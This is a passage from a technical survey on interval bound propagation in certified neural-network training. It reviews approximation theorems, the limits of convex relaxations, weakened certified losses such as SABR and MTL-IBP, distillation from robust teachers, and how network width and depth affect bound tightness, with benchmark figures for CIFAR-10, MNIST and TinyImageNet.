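A different network for the same function can have tighter IBP bounds. On the unit square, 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) also computes the maximum, and its outer ReLU cuts off anything above 1. IBP puts the input of the outer ReLU in [−1, 1], its output in [0, 1] and the final result in [0, 1], which is exact. But if both inputs lie in [0, 0.5], the function's largest value is 0.5, and IBP still gives an upper bound of 1. The same network can have exact bounds on one box and loose bounds on another, so it matters which boxes a theorem covers.

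### Certifiable networks can approximate any function

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves the main positive result. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ above zero, there is a single ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region.

The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice gets its own subnetwork, which outputs 0 where f is well below the slice and 1 where f is well above it. The subnetwork adds up local bumps, functions equal to 1 on one box of a fine grid and 0 a short distance outside it, and caps the sum at 1. Because of the cap, each subnetwork adds at most one slice height to the error, however loose its internal bounds are. On a given box, IBP is exact for slices well below or well above all the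 values of f. It is also exact for slices that f crosses completely, because their subnetworks' outputs actually range from 0 to 1. Errors can therefore arise only in the few slices near the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

A trained network is also a continuous function, so the theorem applies to it. For the PGD-trained CNN7 from *CTBENCH* for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, there is another ReLU network that gives the same answer on every test image and that IBP can certify on every test image where the PGD network is truly robust. This new network approximates each class's lead over its best rival. Because there are only 10,000 test images, δ can be smaller than the narrowest lead that matters. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training does not find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

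*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. The proof requires only that the activation can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off on both sides. Such a function approximates a step when made steep enough, and steps can be combined into bumps.

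Both theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for rounded arithmetic. For any target function, continuous or not, some floating-point network has interval bounds that equal the range of the rounded target on every box within [−1, 1]. The result holds even without an activation function, because rounding makes addition slightly non-linear. So for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes identical predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust.

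### How large the networks must be

The constructions for exact arithmetic are far too large for images. With m inputs, Wang and colleagues' construction uses 4m + 2 ReLU neurons for each bump, compared with 10m − 3 in the original proof. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so each bump takes 12,290 neurons, and a network with about 230,000 hidden neurons, as many as CNN7, could fit only 18 bumps. Splitting the range of every input into just two parts gives 2^3072 grid boxes, or about 10^925. A particular function may need bumps on only some of these boxes, but in general the size of the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

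Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can turn every network into an IBP-friendly one, unless P = NP. For networks that map inputs in [0, 1] to an output in [0, 1], finding the minimum and maximum to within δ is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. For larger δ it is trivial, because 1/2 is always a good enough answer for both, and the same holds when δ is exactly 1/2. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. An efficient conversion would make the problem easy, because IBP could then compute the range in one pass.

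This hardness result applies to the worst case, and the networks in its proof encode logic puzzles rather than image classifiers. It also concerns the computation needed to find a certifiable network, so it does not show that the network must be large. Certified training doesn't have to convert a fixed network either, because it can learn a different function that is easier to certify.

For the CIFAR-10 training images alone, a certifiable network can be fairly small. Give each training image z a detector,

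ReLU(1 − 7 Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − zᵢ − ε) + ReLU(zᵢ − ε − xᵢ)]),

with ε = 8/255. The sum measures how far the input x lies outside the box around z. On that box, every inner ReLU is exactly 0 under IBP, so the detector is exactly 1. Now consider a training image from another class. As Yang and colleagues measured, it differs from z by at least 54/255 in some coordinate. Its own box therefore stays at least 38/255 outside the box of z in that coordinate. Seven times 38/255 is more than 1, so the detector is exactly 0.

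If each class score is the sum of that class's detectors, IBP certifies all 50,000 training images at 8/255. Pixels take only 256 values, so the detectors can share their inner neurons. The network then needs about 1.6 million hidden neurons, seven times as many as CNN7, but it has 307 million connections between its two hidden layers.

This network would be useless on new photographs, because every detector outputs 0 for an image that is far from all the training images. But it shows that a network of practical size can fit the training set with IBP-certifiable predictions. The hard part must be doing so with a network that also generalises.

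### Three points on a line

Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The middle point is labelled positive and the outer two negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network, of any depth or width, allows IBP to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. The proof then uses a more general result: if a network has the same output at two different inputs, IBP's interval for some box strictly between them contains that output. Here, IBP's interval would contain 0 for a box strictly inside (−1, 1), which fits inside a box around 0 with a radius below 1. Enlarging the input box never removes values from IBP's interval,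 so IBP could not certify the middle point at that radius.

The general result holds because IBP ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose the last step of the network adds two neurons, and two inputs lead to the same sum. The midpoint between the two pairs of neuron values also has that sum, even if no input produces that midpoint pair. The midpoint lies inside the box that the two pairs span, and the proof shows, layer by layer, that IBP reaches it from a slightly smaller input box.

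The theorem depends on the demand for every radius below 1. For a fixed radius α below 1, three hidden neurons are enough:

ReLU(1 − K [ReLU(x − α) + ReLU(−α − x)]) − 1/2, with K = 1/(2 − 2α).

IBP gives exactly 1/2 on the box around 0 and exactly −1/2 on the other two boxes. The weight K is 5 for α = 0.9 and 50 for α = 0.99, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. A single network for all radii below 1 would need an infinitely steep slope. The theorem does not apply to floating-point networks because their outputs can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring numbers, without passing through 0.

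Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. In their setting, the points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify all the points if there are at least 2/α + 5 of them, with 2/α rounded up. This threshold is nine points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1.

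Each change of label forces the graph of the network's output to turn, and each turn needs a neuron that stays active from there to one end of the line. The slopes of these neurons can cancel in the true output, but IBP adds their absolute values. With enough points, the interval at one end becomes too wide to exclude 0. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any such set of points robustly, so the limit is on what IBP can certify. This limit disappears with a second hidden layer, which allows one three-neuron detector per point, and CNN7 has six hidden layers.

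### Functions that no network bounds exactly

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which functions a network can represent with exact bounds on every box. They consider piecewise-linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. The table combines their results with earlier ones and with a later result on relaxations that treat several neurons jointly.

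| Relaxation | Increasing, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | All | Not all | Not all | No |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | All | All | Open | No |
| Triangle | All | All | Open | No |
| Several neurons jointly | All | All | All | Yes |

IBP cannot compute exact bounds for any network that represents the convex function |x|. Since |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, a general result of Mirman and colleagues implies that IBP's interval contains 1 on some box strictly between these points, even though the true maximum on that box is below 1.

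The failure of the triangle relaxation on max(x, y) is more surprising, since this function increases with both inputs and its exact range on a box follows from two corners. To prove the failure, Baader and colleagues suppose that some network computes the function with exact bounds, and they examine it near the line x = y. Because a finite network has finitely many linear regions, some point on the line has a small square around it in which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line. They show that, within that square, a network with a single ReLU has triangle bounds at least as tight as the original network's. The only such network that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound is too high.

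This theorem rules out exact bounds on every box, but it is consistent with the approximation theorem because the error can be smaller than any chosen δ. On a square of side s, the triangle bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by s/2. The proof guarantees an error of this kind only on some small square, and a larger network can make that square smaller.

Tighter relaxations may still help training by making more networks usable. A convex function of one input with n straight pieces can be built from a linear term plus one ReLU at each of the n − 1 corners, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2^(n−1) resulting networks, while CROWN with its lower line fixed at 0 is exact for essentially one. Baader and colleagues therefore suggest that tighter relaxations would give certified training more usable networks of the same size, if it could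 overcome the optimisation problems.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations describe several neurons jointly, so they keep some of the dependence that IBP and the triangle relaxation lose. In the maximum example, both x and y are at most 1, so ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. A relaxation that includes this inequality gives an upper bound of y + (1 − y) = 1, which is exact.

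Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that even the best multi-neuron relaxation that handles one layer at a time can have an arbitrarily large error on some networks. In their example, two hidden neurons can produce the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). A convex relaxation that includes two points must also include their midpoint, so it adds (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the neurons can produce but 0 at (1, 1). The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0 instead of 1, and larger output weights increase the error. Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem unless it covers every layer, because extra layers that copy their input can separate the two parts of the network.

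These failures are specific to particular networks, and another network for the same function may do better. Mao and colleagues prove that for any piecewise-linear function and any one input region, some network has exact multi-neuron bounds. Their proof clips the output to its true minimum and maximum. On one fixed box, this clipping makes even IBP exact, as the rewritten maximum network showed. Mao and colleagues claim that single-neuron relaxations cannot match their result, but the theorem they cite, about max(x, y), concerns exact bounds on every box.

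Multi-neuron relaxations have a clearer advantage in verification. For the maximum of d numbers, branch and bound may have to consider 2^(d−1) cases with a single-neuron relaxation, or 512 for ten numbers, but only one with the multi-neuron relaxation. Verifiers of certified networks already use multi-neuron relaxations, but certified training does not, so nobody knows whether training with them would recover clean accuracy.

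### Whether any of this predicts a loss on CIFAR-10

None of these theorems predicts a loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or 8/255. Exact bounds are a stricter requirement than certification, since a verifier only needs to show that the true class keeps the highest score.

The three-point theorem applies only when the radius can come arbitrarily close to half the distance between classes. For the CIFAR-10 training images, this limit, half the smallest distance between classes, is 27/255, so a radius of 8/255 is about 30% of it. On MNIST, the larger radius of 0.3 is 81% of the limit, yet certified training loses far less clean accuracy there than on CIFAR-10. If closeness to the limit caused the loss, the loss should be larger on MNIST. Mirman and colleagues have therefore not explained the accuracy gap.

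Limits on IBP also matter less for the published certified accuracies, because complete verifiers, not IBP, computed them. IBP can restrict the final network only through the training loss.

The existence theorems place no limit on network size, so they do not rule out the view that interval bounds over-constrain the weights of a network of fixed size. CNN7, for example, may be large enough for an accurate classifier but too small for one that IBP can also certify.

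A lower bound on size could settle this. It might state that any network with 70% clean accuracy and 35% IBP-certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 needs at least N neurons. If CNN7 had fewer than N neurons, no training method could get it to those figures. To be useful, the bound would have to apply to accuracy on new images, since a network can memorise the training images with a detector for each. It would also have to be specific to certifiable networks, because a PGD-trained CNN7 already beats both figures if accuracy under attack replaces certified accuracy.

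Baader and colleagues left the required network size as an open question in 2019, and the later theorems do not answer it for image classification. Proving a lower bound would be difficult without a mathematical description of which images show a frog. Proving that a network is large enough could be easier, because a single CNN7 with 70% clean accuracy and 35% IBP-certified accuracy would be proof, however its weights were found. Without either result, the best evidence on size comes from training wider and deeper networks.

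## What happens when the certified loss is weakened

If interval bounds in the training loss lower clean accuracy, a loss that depends on them less should restore some of it. Most recent certified training methods weaken the loss this way, by combining interval bounds with adversarial attacks. They have regained much of the lost accuracy at small radii, but little on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Four weaker losses

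In *Certified Training*, Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, which applies IBP to a small box inside the permitted one. A PGD attack first finds a point with a high loss, and SABR then propagates a box of radius λε around that point, moving the centre inwards if the small box would extend outside the permitted one. With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.25, for example, the small box has a radius of 2/255, and its centre lies at most 6/255 from the image. SABR is equivalent to IBP at λ = 1 and to adversarial training at λ = 0. The attack searches the whole permitted box for any λ, so the network still trains against perturbations of the full radius.

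TAPS splits the network by depth. It uses IBP on the early layers to get a box of possible values for a hidden layer, then uses an attack to search that box for values that lead to a high loss. The box includes values that no permitted image produces, which can make the loss too high, but the attack may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the loss too low. Mao and colleagues explain that these two errors partly cancel. IBP's error also grows exponentially with depth, so using IBP only on the early layers avoids much of it. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small input box instead of the full one.

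MTL-IBP runs an attack and IBP separately and mixes the two losses:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss.

CC-IBP mixes the logit differences instead. For each wrong class, it adds (1 − α) times the difference on the attacked image to α times IBP's upper bound on the difference, then computes the cross-entropy from the results.

The two-class network described earlier has a true worst-case loss of 0.55 and an IBP loss of 1.04. If the attack finds the worst point and α is 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1.04, or about 0.60. CC-IBP instead mixes the logit differences, −0.3 and 0.6, to get −0.21, which gives a loss of 0.59. De Palma notes that the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss when both use the same α and a convex loss such as cross-entropy.

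### Why the proofs remain valid

None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the attack on the two-class network finds only a point where the logit difference is −1. MTL-IBP then gives 0.39 and CC-IBP gives 0.36, both below the true worst case of 0.55. SABR can miss a worse point outside its small box, and TAPS can miss one inside its hidden-layer box. A low training loss therefore no longer proves that the network is robust, even on the training images.

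The certificates are still valid when the training loss is weakened, because a verifier computes new bounds from the finished weights over the whole permitted box, and this method gives valid bounds for any weights. A weaker loss can, however, make a proof harder to find.

Weakening the certified loss makes proofs harder to find, so these methods depend on strong verifiers. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) say in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that better branch-and-bound verifiers motivated the mixed losses. For the originally published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a single pass of CROWN bounds certifies 51.35% of the test images, while branch and bound certifies 63.24%. At 8/255 the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%, so the stronger verifier adds little there. Verification was also slower for these methods at 2/255, where Kaulen and colleagues needed an average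 of 47 seconds per image for networks trained with MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR, compared with 7 for plain IBP.

### Lowering λ and α

The most direct way to test a weaker certified loss is to change only λ. Mao and colleagues did this for SABR on CNN7, using CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As they lowered λ from 1, tightness (how close IBP's bounds are to the exact ones) fell sharply, while clean and certified accuracy both rose. Both kept rising until tightness dropped below about 0.5, at λ = 0.4. They found similar behaviour in other mixed methods when they varied the strength of the bounds.

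Varying λ gives better evidence than comparing methods, because the network, the radius and the training method stay the same. It shows that a strong IBP term lowers clean accuracy and, over part of the range, certified accuracy too. But it doesn't show how, because lowering λ constrains the weights less and may also make the loss easier to optimise or keep more neurons active.

Melis and colleagues found the same pattern on TinyImageNet when they lowered α in AD-CERT from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean and attacked accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped steeply as the verifier could prove robustness for fewer inputs.

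The turning point at λ = 0.4 is not a general rule. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the settings together, they got much smaller values of λ at the small radii. The next table gives the ranges across the networks they list.

| Dataset and radius | λ in SABR | α in MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.012 to 0.029 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.305 to 0.5 | 0.216 to 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 |

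The search allowed values between 0.001 and 0.5, so the best settings may lie below this range on TinyImageNet and above it at 8/255. At 2/255, the attacks selected by the search also had more than twice the radius used in testing. These stronger attacks shift the emphasis further towards the adversarial loss, which may be why such small values of λ and α work.

Even an α as small as 0.002 can keep a network from becoming as hard to verify as a PGD-trained one, because the IBP loss can be very large. On a PGD-trained network at 2/255, IBP's output box was about 1,000 times too wide, and cross-entropy grows in proportion to the logit difference once the difference is large. Such a loss can still exceed the adversarial loss after it is multiplied by 0.002.

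### Small and large radii

Weakening the loss helps much more at small radii than at 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy on CNN7 in *CTBENCH*, with certified accuracy in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 (55.99) | 48.51 (35.28) | 26.77 (19.82) |
| TAPS | 74.44 (61.27) | 49.96 (35.25) | 28.64 (21.58) |
| STAPS | 77.05 (64.21) | 51.49 (35.11) | 30.63 (22.31) |
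| SABR | 77.86 (63.61) | 52.71 (35.34) | 30.58 (20.96) |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 (64.41) | 54.28 (35.41) | 35.97 (27.73) |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP has 11.3 points more clean accuracy than IBP, 8.4 points more certified accuracy and 11.6 points more accuracy under attack. A network of the same design can therefore be both more accurate and more robust than the one trained with IBP, so IBP's low clean accuracy at this radius did not come in exchange for extra robustness.

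At 8/255, MTL-IBP has 5.8 points higher clean accuracy than plain IBP and nearly the same certified accuracy. Part of that gain reflects poor tuning of plain IBP. After the wider search by Kaulen and colleagues, the advantage of the weaker loss shrank to 3.2 points at 8/255 but was still 10.7 points at 2/255.

The link described earlier between low tightness and high certified accuracy also depends on the radius. It is clear only at small radii. At large radii, the network with the highest certified accuracy did not always have the lowest tightness. Mao and colleagues conclude that training should reduce the pressure on the weights "cleverly", because careless reductions can lower certified accuracy when the radius is large.

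At 8/255, the tuned networks trained with a further weakened loss have higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. One SABR network with λ = 0.5 has 54.93% clean and 34.96% certified accuracy, while another with λ = 0.305 has 59.12% and 28.68%, a gain of 4.2 points and a loss of 6.3. With MTL-IBP, going from α = 0.5 to α = 0.216 raises clean accuracy by 3.8 points and lowers certified accuracy by 2.2. Other settings also differ within each pair, but neither pair shows the improvement in both accuracies that weakening the loss brings at 2/255.

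### Keeping the clean loss in plain IBP

Plain IBP can also weaken the certified loss, by putting a weight κ on the clean loss. Its objective has the same form as MTL-IBP's, with the clean image in place of the attacked one and α equal to 1 − κ. The clean loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, so any κ above zero lowers the objective below the full IBP bound.

Kaulen and colleagues kept κ higher for longer in their tuned IBP networks than was recent practice, and often used a longer warm-up and ramp-up. They define the final κ as a multiple of the starting κ. The table shows the product of that multiple and the starting κ, which is the weight that remains after ramp-up.

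| CIFAR-10 radius | Starting κ | Final κ | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 75.26 | 54.29 |
| | 0.77 | 0.51 | 71.40 | 55.54 |
| | 0.26 | 0.18 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 62.20 | 28.33 |
| | 0.70 | 0.50 | 56.87 | 32.83 |
| | 0.71 | 0.46 | 50.98 | 35.35 |

At 2/255, the network with the highest κ has 7.8 points more clean accuracy than the IBP network in *CTBENCH* and 1.7 points less certified accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy falls much more for each point of clean accuracy gained. Between the first two networks at that radius, clean accuracy rises by 5.3 points and certified accuracy falls by 4.5 points.

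The search changed many settings at once, so these rows do not isolate the effect of κ. For instance, the third network at 8/255 trained at about 1.5 times the test radius, while the other two trained at almost exactly the test radius. This probably explains much of the third network's lower clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy.

Even with a high κ, plain IBP at 2/255 stays well behind the methods that use attacks. The clean loss doesn't make the network robust, so the IBP term must provide all the robustness as well as the provability. In SABR and MTL-IBP, attacks can provide most of the robustness, which is probably why these methods can use much weaker bounds without losing certified accuracy.

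### Copying the features of a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 reduce the bounds' influence on training in another way, by giving the certified network an adversarially trained teacher. In both studies, teacher and student are CNN7 networks, so accurate, robust weights already exist for the student's architecture. The question is how much of the teacher's behaviour the student can copy while remaining certifiable.

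De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's features, the values that enter its last linear layer, towards the teacher's features on the clean image. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes the student's value on an attacked image with the student's IBP interval, using the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the further end of the mixed interval, summed over all features.

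Suppose α is 0.1, the teacher's value is 2, and the student's value under attack is also 2, but its IBP interval is [0, 12]. The mixed interval is [1.8, 3], and the penalty is (3 − 2)² = 1. This penalty comes entirely from the student's wide bounds, since the student matches the teacher on the attacked image. CC-Dist therefore encourages the student both to copy the teacher and to keep its features easy to bound.

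AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, starts from the MTL-IBP formula but replaces the true label in the adversarial loss with a teacher's output probabilities on the clean image. The IBP loss, which is computed from the bounds, still uses the true label. With ordinary labels, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class pulls further ahead, so it has no finite optimum. With a teacher that gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 and "bird" 0.1, the loss is lowest when their logits differ by ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. It may also remove a reason for the weights to grow, and growing weights widen interval bounds.

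The table compares each method with its closest equivalent without a teacher. The first pair comes from De Palma's experiments, averaged over six runs, and the second uses the *CTBENCH* code.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 (63.51) | 81.59 (64.43) | 78.82 (64.41) | 79.21 (65.08) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 (34.89) | 55.18 (35.05) | 54.28 (35.41) | 53.69 (35.84) |
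| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 (26.45) | 43.86 (27.61) | 35.97 (27.73) | 40.06 (28.19) |
| ImageNet (64×64), 1/255 | 26.41 (13.56) | 28.62 (14.12) | – | – |

CC-Dist raises clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points in every setting, and it clearly raises certified accuracy in every setting except 8/255. De Palma also added teachers to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, all three gained 1.4 to 3.1 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gained less than a point, which was within the experimental uncertainty.

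Melis and colleagues compared the two methods using the same teacher, code and verifier. At 2/255, CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT (81.04% against 79.21%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). CC-Dist's accuracy under attack was also 1.6 points higher, so its certified accuracy was lower because its robustness was harder to prove. The comparison somewhat favours AD-CERT, because both methods used settings tuned for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own version of CC-Dist certifies 4.6 points more.

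### Training or capacity

The CC-Dist students use the same CNN7 architecture as earlier certified networks, yet at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet they beat CC-IBP in both clean and certified accuracy. CNN7 is therefore large enough to achieve these better results, so part of the earlier loss of accuracy came from training rather than the network's size.

The teacher's features may not fully explain the improvement, because training a network to imitate another of the same design can help even in ordinary training, apparently by acting as a regulariser. De Palma tested this with ordinarily trained teachers, which gave worse results than robust ones, so robust features do seem to matter. They are not the only way to reach these accuracies, though, since the tuned SABR network of Kaulen and colleagues, which has no teacher, does about as well as CC-Dist at 2/255. Tuning on the test set inflates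 both results, but the argument about capacity still holds because it requires only that one good set of weights exists.

An experiment by Melis and colleagues indicates how much the IBP term still lowers accuracy. They trained students with only the adversarial part of AD-CERT. At 2/255, the student reached 88.64% clean and 73.62% attacked accuracy, practically matching its teacher. With the same teacher and the IBP term included, the student reached 79.21% and 68.39%. At 8/255, the two experiments used different teachers, so only the drops from teacher to student are comparable. Clean accuracy fell 1.9 points below the teacher's without the IBP term and 19.9 points below with it. The student can therefore come close to its teacher's accuracy, and nearly all the loss appears when training must also keep the student's interval bounds narrow.

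### The accuracy still missing

The next table shows how far clean accuracy has risen from plain IBP towards PGD. The MNIST networks come from AD-CERT, the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 from the tuned SABR, and the other two from CC-Dist. All five certify about as many images as MTL-IBP does in *CTBENCH*.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | Best weakened loss | PGD | Share of gap recovered | Points missing |
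|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 | 99.25 | 99.47 | 63% | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 | 98.85 | 99.43 | 35% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 | 81.96 | 88.67 | 68% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 | 55.18 | 78.71 | 22% | 23.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 | 43.86 | 46.78 | 85% | 2.9 |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weaker losses recover a smaller share of the gap in clean accuracy at the larger radius. At 2/255, accepting a lower certified accuracy narrows the gap further. One SABR network with 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified accuracy reduces the gap to 5.6 points and still certifies more images than plain IBP.

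Inactive neurons may explain part of the accuracy gap at 8/255. Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP have more active neurons at radius 0.3 than at 0.1, while those trained with plain IBP do not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also left more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one, but none of the certified methods did. Weakening the loss therefore does not seem to reactivate enough neurons where the gap is widest.

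De Palma suspects instead that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, since a different kind of architecture certifies more images there. The results with weakened losses can't confirm this or rule it out. At the smaller radii, finding one better network was enough to show that CNN7 had unused capacity. No better network was found at 8/255, but that could be because the training methods all still rely on interval bounds.

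## Width, depth and type of network

Networks larger than CNN7 have so far recovered very little of the clean accuracy lost at 8/255, though they should recover some if CNN7 is too small to be both accurate and certifiable. Doubling the width of CNN7 usually adds less than a point, plain IBP training gets worse beyond seven layers, and residual networks do no better than CNN7. Part of the reason is that interval bounds depend on a network's shape, even before training starts.

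### Tightness before training

In a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons, n paths connect each input to each output. With random weights, about half of the path effects are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel and their sum typically grows only as √n. IBP adds their absolute values, so its total grows as n, and tightness τ falls as 1/√n.

Mao and colleagues derive the formula for Gaussian weights. Suppose all weights have standard deviation 1 and a single input can move by 1. A standard normal variable has an average size of √(2/π). A path effect is the product of two such weights, so its average size is 2/π, and IBP's radius averages 2n/π. For the exact radius, hold the weights of one layer fixed. The sum over all paths is then normally distributed, with a standard deviation close to √n, so its average size is about √(2n/π). Dividing the exact radius by IBP's gives

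τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For n = 500 this is 0.056, and for n = 2,000 it is 0.028. Strictly, the formula divides one average by another, which is not quite the same as the average tightness of a random network.

The size of the initial weights makes no difference, since rescaling a layer leaves τ unchanged.

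With more layers, the losses multiply. The proof groups the layers into pairs, and each pair loses at least the factor above. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons,

τ ≤ τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is the number of complete pairs. Six layers with 500 neurons each give at most 0.00018, so IBP's box is on average at least 5,700 times too wide. Doubling the width lowers this limit by a factor of 2.8, while adding two layers lowers it by a factor of 18.

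ReLU networks are slightly tighter than linear ones at initialisation. About half the neurons are off for any given image, so a wide two-layer ReLU network behaves like a linear one of half the width, and its τ is larger by a factor of √2. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues measured factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. They also varied the width and depth of an untrained CNN7. As predicted, tightness fell gradually with width and exponentially with depth.

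### Passing a box through a narrow layer

These formulas suggest that narrow networks should suit IBP best. However, Mao and colleagues also prove a theorem about reconstruction that favours width.

Images have many pixels but may vary in far fewer independent ways. Suppose the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, tilted at random. A linear layer with k neurons can record a point's position in the subspace, and a second layer can rebuild all d coordinates without error. Perturbed inputs, however, fill a box that extends beyond the subspace. When d is much larger than k, the radius after reconstruction, as a multiple of the original, is about

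√(2k/π) for the smallest possible box, and

2k/π for IBP's box.

For k = 100 these are 8 and 64. Even the best box grows, because each rebuilt coordinate depends on many input coordinates and an attacker can move all of them at once. A layer with d neurons can copy the input, and then neither box grows. A layer as wide as the data's true dimension is therefore enough to reconstruct points, but reconstructing boxes without growth generally requires one as wide as the input.

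Under the theorem, width helps only once it reaches d. Below that, a wider layer gives a looser box, and at d the network still has to learn weights that nearly copy the input. If the subspace lined up with a few pixels, k neurons would also be enough. More importantly, a classifier doesn't have to reconstruct its input and can discard any detail its decision doesn't need.

The theorem also does little to explain why widening CNN7 would help. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and each convolutional layer of CNN7 already has at least 32,768 neurons. Only the linear layer, with 512 neurons, is narrower than the input, and it stays that size in the wide CNN7 that Kaulen and colleagues describe. De Palma enlarged that layer to 1,024 neurons for ImageNet with 1,000 classes, so that the network would have more features than classes.

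### Why training fails to use more layers

Training raises tightness, so tightness at initialisation does not determine which width and depth work best. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 using IBP. The share of training images that IBP could certify, a measure of how well a network fits its data, peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness after training fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose.

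They interpret the rise as stronger regularisation. Deeper networks start with exponentially looser bounds, so training has to constrain the weights more to compensate, and the network fits the data less well.

The decline must come from gradient descent failing to find suitable weights that exist. ReLU outputs are never negative, so an extra layer that copies its input passes every interval on unchanged. If the extra layers are wide enough, a nine-layer network can therefore reproduce any seven-layer network exactly, with the same IBP bounds. Its best possible certified accuracy on the training set is at least as high. Overfitting cannot explain the decline, because the decline appears on the training images themselves.

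Initialisation may be part of the problem. Researchers usually scale the initial weights so that IBP's intervals stay about equally wide from layer to layer. The exact radius is τ times IBP's radius, so if τ falls exponentially with depth, the exact radius does too. A deep network then barely responds to the image at the start of training. Batch normalisation can amplify the response, but it widens the intervals by the same factor. Mao and colleagues' theory does not predict the turning point at seven layers, and a different initialisation or training schedule might move it.

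### Recurrent networks

Depth does not always loosen interval bounds. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and applies the same kind of step at each, so a long document turns it into a very deep network. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, ask when IBP still works over such long chains. In their setting, each step computes

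new state = T × old state + input,

where T is a matrix.

If T has no negative entries, effects carried forward from earlier steps never change sign, so IBP loses no cancellation between them. IBP also loses no cancellation if T is diagonal, since each number in the state then depends only on its own past. Mamba and minGRU, two recent recurrent designs, meet both conditions because they multiply each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1. Given intervals for these factors and for the inputs, the bounds lose no further precision, however long the text. The intervals themselves can still be very imprecise.

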